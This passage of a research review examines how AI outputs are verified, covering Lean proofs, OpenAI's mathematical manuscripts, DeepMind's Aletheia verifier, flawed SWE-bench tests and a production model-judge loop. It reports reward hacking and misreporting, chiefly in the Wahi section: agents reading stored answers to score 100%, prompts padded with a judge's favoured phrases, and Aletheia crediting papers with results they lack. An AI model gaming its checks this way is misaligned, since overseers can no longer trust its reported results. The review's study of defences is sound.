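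Majority votes are a less fragile reward, but they have the same weakness. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), models trained on their own majority answers improved at first and then got rapidly worse. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept training stable, which suggests they caused the decline, but identifying them requires known answers. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that errors in the votes can cancel out when training combines many different problems, although training on known answers still gave better final results.

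That works only if the errors are unrelated. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how training reinforces a shared habit, such as favouring a particular number, on every problem at once. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Adding more training problems makes this collapse worse.

### Checks in training and checks on each answer

The anchors in these methods do their work before anyone uses the model. What happens to a new answer is a separate design choice:

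| Method | Anchor | How training uses it | Check on a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Known answers and test programs | Sets the reward | A second attempt by the same model |
| Learning to Self-Verify | Reference answers | Labels solutions as right or wrong | None required, but the model's verdicts can inform a vote |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades for proofs and critiques | Trains the graders that set later rewards | Self-evaluation, plus 64 critiques per proof on hard problems |
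| RecurSE | Human-verified labels for 100 prompts | Decides when to stop | None, since the judge's verdict is the final output |

Training lowers a model's error rate on problems like those it trained on, but it doesn't identify the remaining errors. After SCoRe training, about 35% of the programs that Gemini wrote for HumanEval still failed the tests, even after a second attempt. If a developer has tests for a new request, running them takes little compute and catches such failures. If no tests exist, the trained model's second attempt is still useful, because it fixed 15.2% of the programs and broke only 3.0%.

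## Proof assistants, test suites and model judges in working systems

Experiments usually give the verifier a clear task, such as checking a graph colouring, and a fixed set of problems. In a working system, someone has to write the specification, pay for every check and keep the checker up to date as the rest of the system changes. Reports from working systems are the best evidence on what this involves. They are weaker evidence of how much accuracy a verifier adds, because developers rarely run the same system without one for comparison, and they report most of the figures themselves.

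### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant that treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". A proof that $A$ implies $B$ is a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$. If $f$ is such a function and $a$ is a proof of $A$, then $f(a)$ is a proof of $B$:

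$$f : A \to B, \quad a : A \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(a) : B$$

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step in this way. If someone applies $f$ to a proof of some other statement, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Search programs and language models can help write a proof, but their reliability doesn't matter because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The proof is a certificate, so the reader has to trust only the kernel and the axioms.

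Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry". That rules out openly skipped steps, but an author could still assume a hard step as an axiom instead of proving it. A careful reader would therefore also have Lean list the axioms behind each theorem.

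The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $a - b$ is never negative, although that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who knows the field has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. For the ten August results, OpenAI's staff helped to write the Lean versions, and in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness.

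### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

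A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel is good at catching such errors because the step after a wrong sign usually no longer follows. OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

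Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only fatal errors people found within a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results Lean hasn't checked.

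Even when experts have read more of the manuscripts, comparing error rates between results with and without Lean proofs won't show how much Lean improved accuracy, because the results with Lean proofs may have been easier or more important than the rest. The collection also doesn't show how often the model is right in general because, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

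The release does suggest that volume is itself a problem. A model can produce hundreds of manuscripts faster than specialists can read them, but a formal check takes only computation once someone has approved the statement. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's times as 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. Checking added about a fifth to the time, though one famous problem may not be typical.

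### Aletheia's verifier

Formal checking needs a formal statement, and in many areas of research nobody has yet written the definitions it would use. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives this as a reason for checking proofs in ordinary language. The paper describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. Each role makes several calls to a Gemini model. The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

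Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because the model found more flaws when it was given a finished solution without the reasoning that had led to it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong answer, but they haven't tested which explanation is right.

Aletheia can decline to answer, so its results have two parts:

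| Test | Problems answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad level) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic (PhD-level exercises) | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| FirstProof (lemmas from current research), two runs | 6 of 10 in each run | 9 of 12 |
| Erdős problems listed as open | 212 of 700 | 63 of the 200 that experts could grade |

Aletheia's published result on FirstProof is six out of ten, which counts a problem as solved if *either* of two runs was right. One run was right on four of its six answers and the other on five, so three of the twelve answers Aletheia returned after all its own checks were wrong. Expert graders had to pick the better answer to each problem, so the six is an oracle accuracy for two samples. Two of the seven experts who graded problem 8 did not rate the counted solution correct.

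The Erdős study shows how much less reliable a verifier's approval is when right answers are rare. In December 2025, Aletheia tried 700 of the problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, using an older and weaker base model. The verifier cut the experts' reading from 700 problems to 212 answers, but 137 of the 200 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed. If Aletheia had no right answer to any of the 488 problems it left unanswered, then it approved a wrong answer on 137 of the 625 problems it got wrong, or 22%. That rate would be tolerable on an exam where most answers are right, but here there were only 63 right answers to find, and the approved wrong answers outnumbered them by more than two to one.

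Of those 63 answers, only 13 addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of some other reading of the problem, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues say that the model tends to answer whichever reading is easiest. Lean would not have caught these, because a formal proof of the wrong reading would also have passed.

The verifier also had trouble with references. Without web access, the model invented papers. After Google trained it to use search, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain, which is harder to check than whether a paper exists. In one case, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 article that does not contain it.

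Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think, the reasoning system that Aletheia is built on, without Aletheia's three roles. With the same base model, Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think on the olympiad and PhD-level tests at every amount of computation they tried. This comes close to a controlled comparison, although it changes the prompts, the verifier and the reviser together. They also report that Deep Think, using about twice the computation, solved only 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had meaningfully solved. That result is much weaker evidence because the comparison included only problems Aletheia had solved, so Deep Think could not have outscored it.

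*Turing Agent* (2026) describes two newer systems, Danus and Ansatz, in which a language model reviews intermediate claims before the system stores them for later use. A single false claim that the model accepts could undermine many later proofs, much as one sign error undermined three of OpenAI's manuscripts.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, works this way. A model reads a description of a fault or a missing feature and changes the code. The benchmark then checks the change by running hidden tests from the project's own fix.

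In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In July, it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

Tests based on one particular solution can easily reject other correct ones, because they may include requirements that aren't in the bug report. Suppose the report describes a crash when a user leaves the date blank. The original programmer fixed this with a new function called `safe_date`, and the tests call `safe_date` directly. Another programmer could stop the crash just as well with a function of a different name, and the tests would fail. The original programmer may also have changed the wording of an error message. If the tests check for the new wording, a fix that keeps the old wording would fail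 too.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models often failed. Flawed tests are one reason for failing, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500, so a model that solved every problem as described could score as low as 84%. A model that scores higher may be guessing the missing requirements well, or may have seen the original fixes during training.

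The same flaws would do more damage in a system that uses tests to decide whether to retry. Suppose a generator writes a correct program 80% of the time, and the tests reject every correct program on 30% of tasks but make no other errors. The system accepts

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$$

of first attempts. Of the 44% it rejects, more than half are correct. It then tells the generator to fix programs that have nothing wrong with them, and the generator can only pass by matching details that nobody asked for. Real test suites also make the opposite error and accept some wrong programs.

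### A model judge in production

Many tasks have neither a formal specification nor usable tests, so developers use a language model as the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of doing this in production, mostly for contract review. The system improves its own prompts. One model proposes a prompt change, the system runs the new prompt on a set of test cases, and it keeps the change if the score does not fall. For tasks with free-form answers, a model judge decides whether each case passes.

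Wahi counts eleven ways in which the score went wrong, although the paper labels twelve:

| Source of the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Judge: too lenient | It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that never released memory; a human expert gave 1 |
| Judge: wrong priorities | It failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, although the agent had found an illegal 36-month term |
| Judge: fixed on wording | It failed sound reasoning that lacked a standard phrase |
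| Judge: score before reasons | It chose a score first and then justified it |
| Scoring: silent default | A program replaced unreadable ratings with 3 out of 5 |
| Scoring: format | Correct answers in an unexpected format crashed the scoring program |
| Scoring: word overlap | Correct quotations failed because they left out standard text |
| Labels: reversed | A data error marked clauses that broke the rules as acceptable |
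| Labels: impossible case | One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation |
| Optimisation: stolen answers | Agents read the answers from stored files and scored 100%; without file access they scored 68.1% |
| Optimisation: copied phrases | Prompts filled with the judge's favourite terms raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no more faults found |
| Optimisation: too few examples | A judge that matched 80% of the labels on 15 code directories matched only 51.9% on all 54 |

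Errors like these do more harm in a loop than in a single check, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. In the silent-default case, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could then no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a 3 for every score. Because human ratings are often close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. In the reversed-label case, an agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, but the example was labelled as having no violation, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to improve the score.

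Wahi's remedy is to let the judge advise and have fixed rules decide. Each proposed change goes through four steps:

1. A program checks the change. It normally allows at most two edits to the instructions and one new example, rejects any instruction to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still has a valid format.
2. A language model called the Teacher reads the change and approves or rejects it.
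3. If both approve, the system applies the change and runs the test cases again.
4. If the pass rate has fallen, the system reverses the change.

The Teacher can't overrule the program, just as the soft critics in LLM-Modulo can't overrule the hard ones. Wahi also keeps agents away from stored answers and includes a few impossible cases, like the one with the full stop. An agent can't pass those without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign that it cheated.

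Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the Teacher approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that reading a change is a poor way to predict its effect.

The 13 overstate how much harm the fixed rules prevented. One is the silent-default incident, in which, by Wahi's account, the system promoted the broken prompt and only a person noticed. Two others happened because the optimiser followed written instructions that allowed three new examples, while the program enforced a limit of one that the optimiser had not been given. Short experiments seldom reveal this kind of drift between two copies of a rule.

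The last step is not always independent of the judge either. When the answers are free-form, the judge decides which ones pass, so a prompt full of phrases the judge scores highly would raise the pass rate and survive step 4.

Wahi also claims that rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help, but that asking for its reasons before its score did. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 25 of the 54 code directories at first, on 23 after several rewrites, and on 28 when it gave its reasons first. Asking for reasons first takes almost no effort to try, but the evidence for it is weak, because the differences are only a few directories in single runs and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

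In one round with 100 test cases, the models that diagnosed faults, proposed the change and graded it used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the test cases used about 45 million. The checks in step 1 take almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first even if they rarely find anything. They found nothing in that round. Wahi did not report results for the same loops without the fixed rules, so it is unknown how much the rules improved the final prompts.
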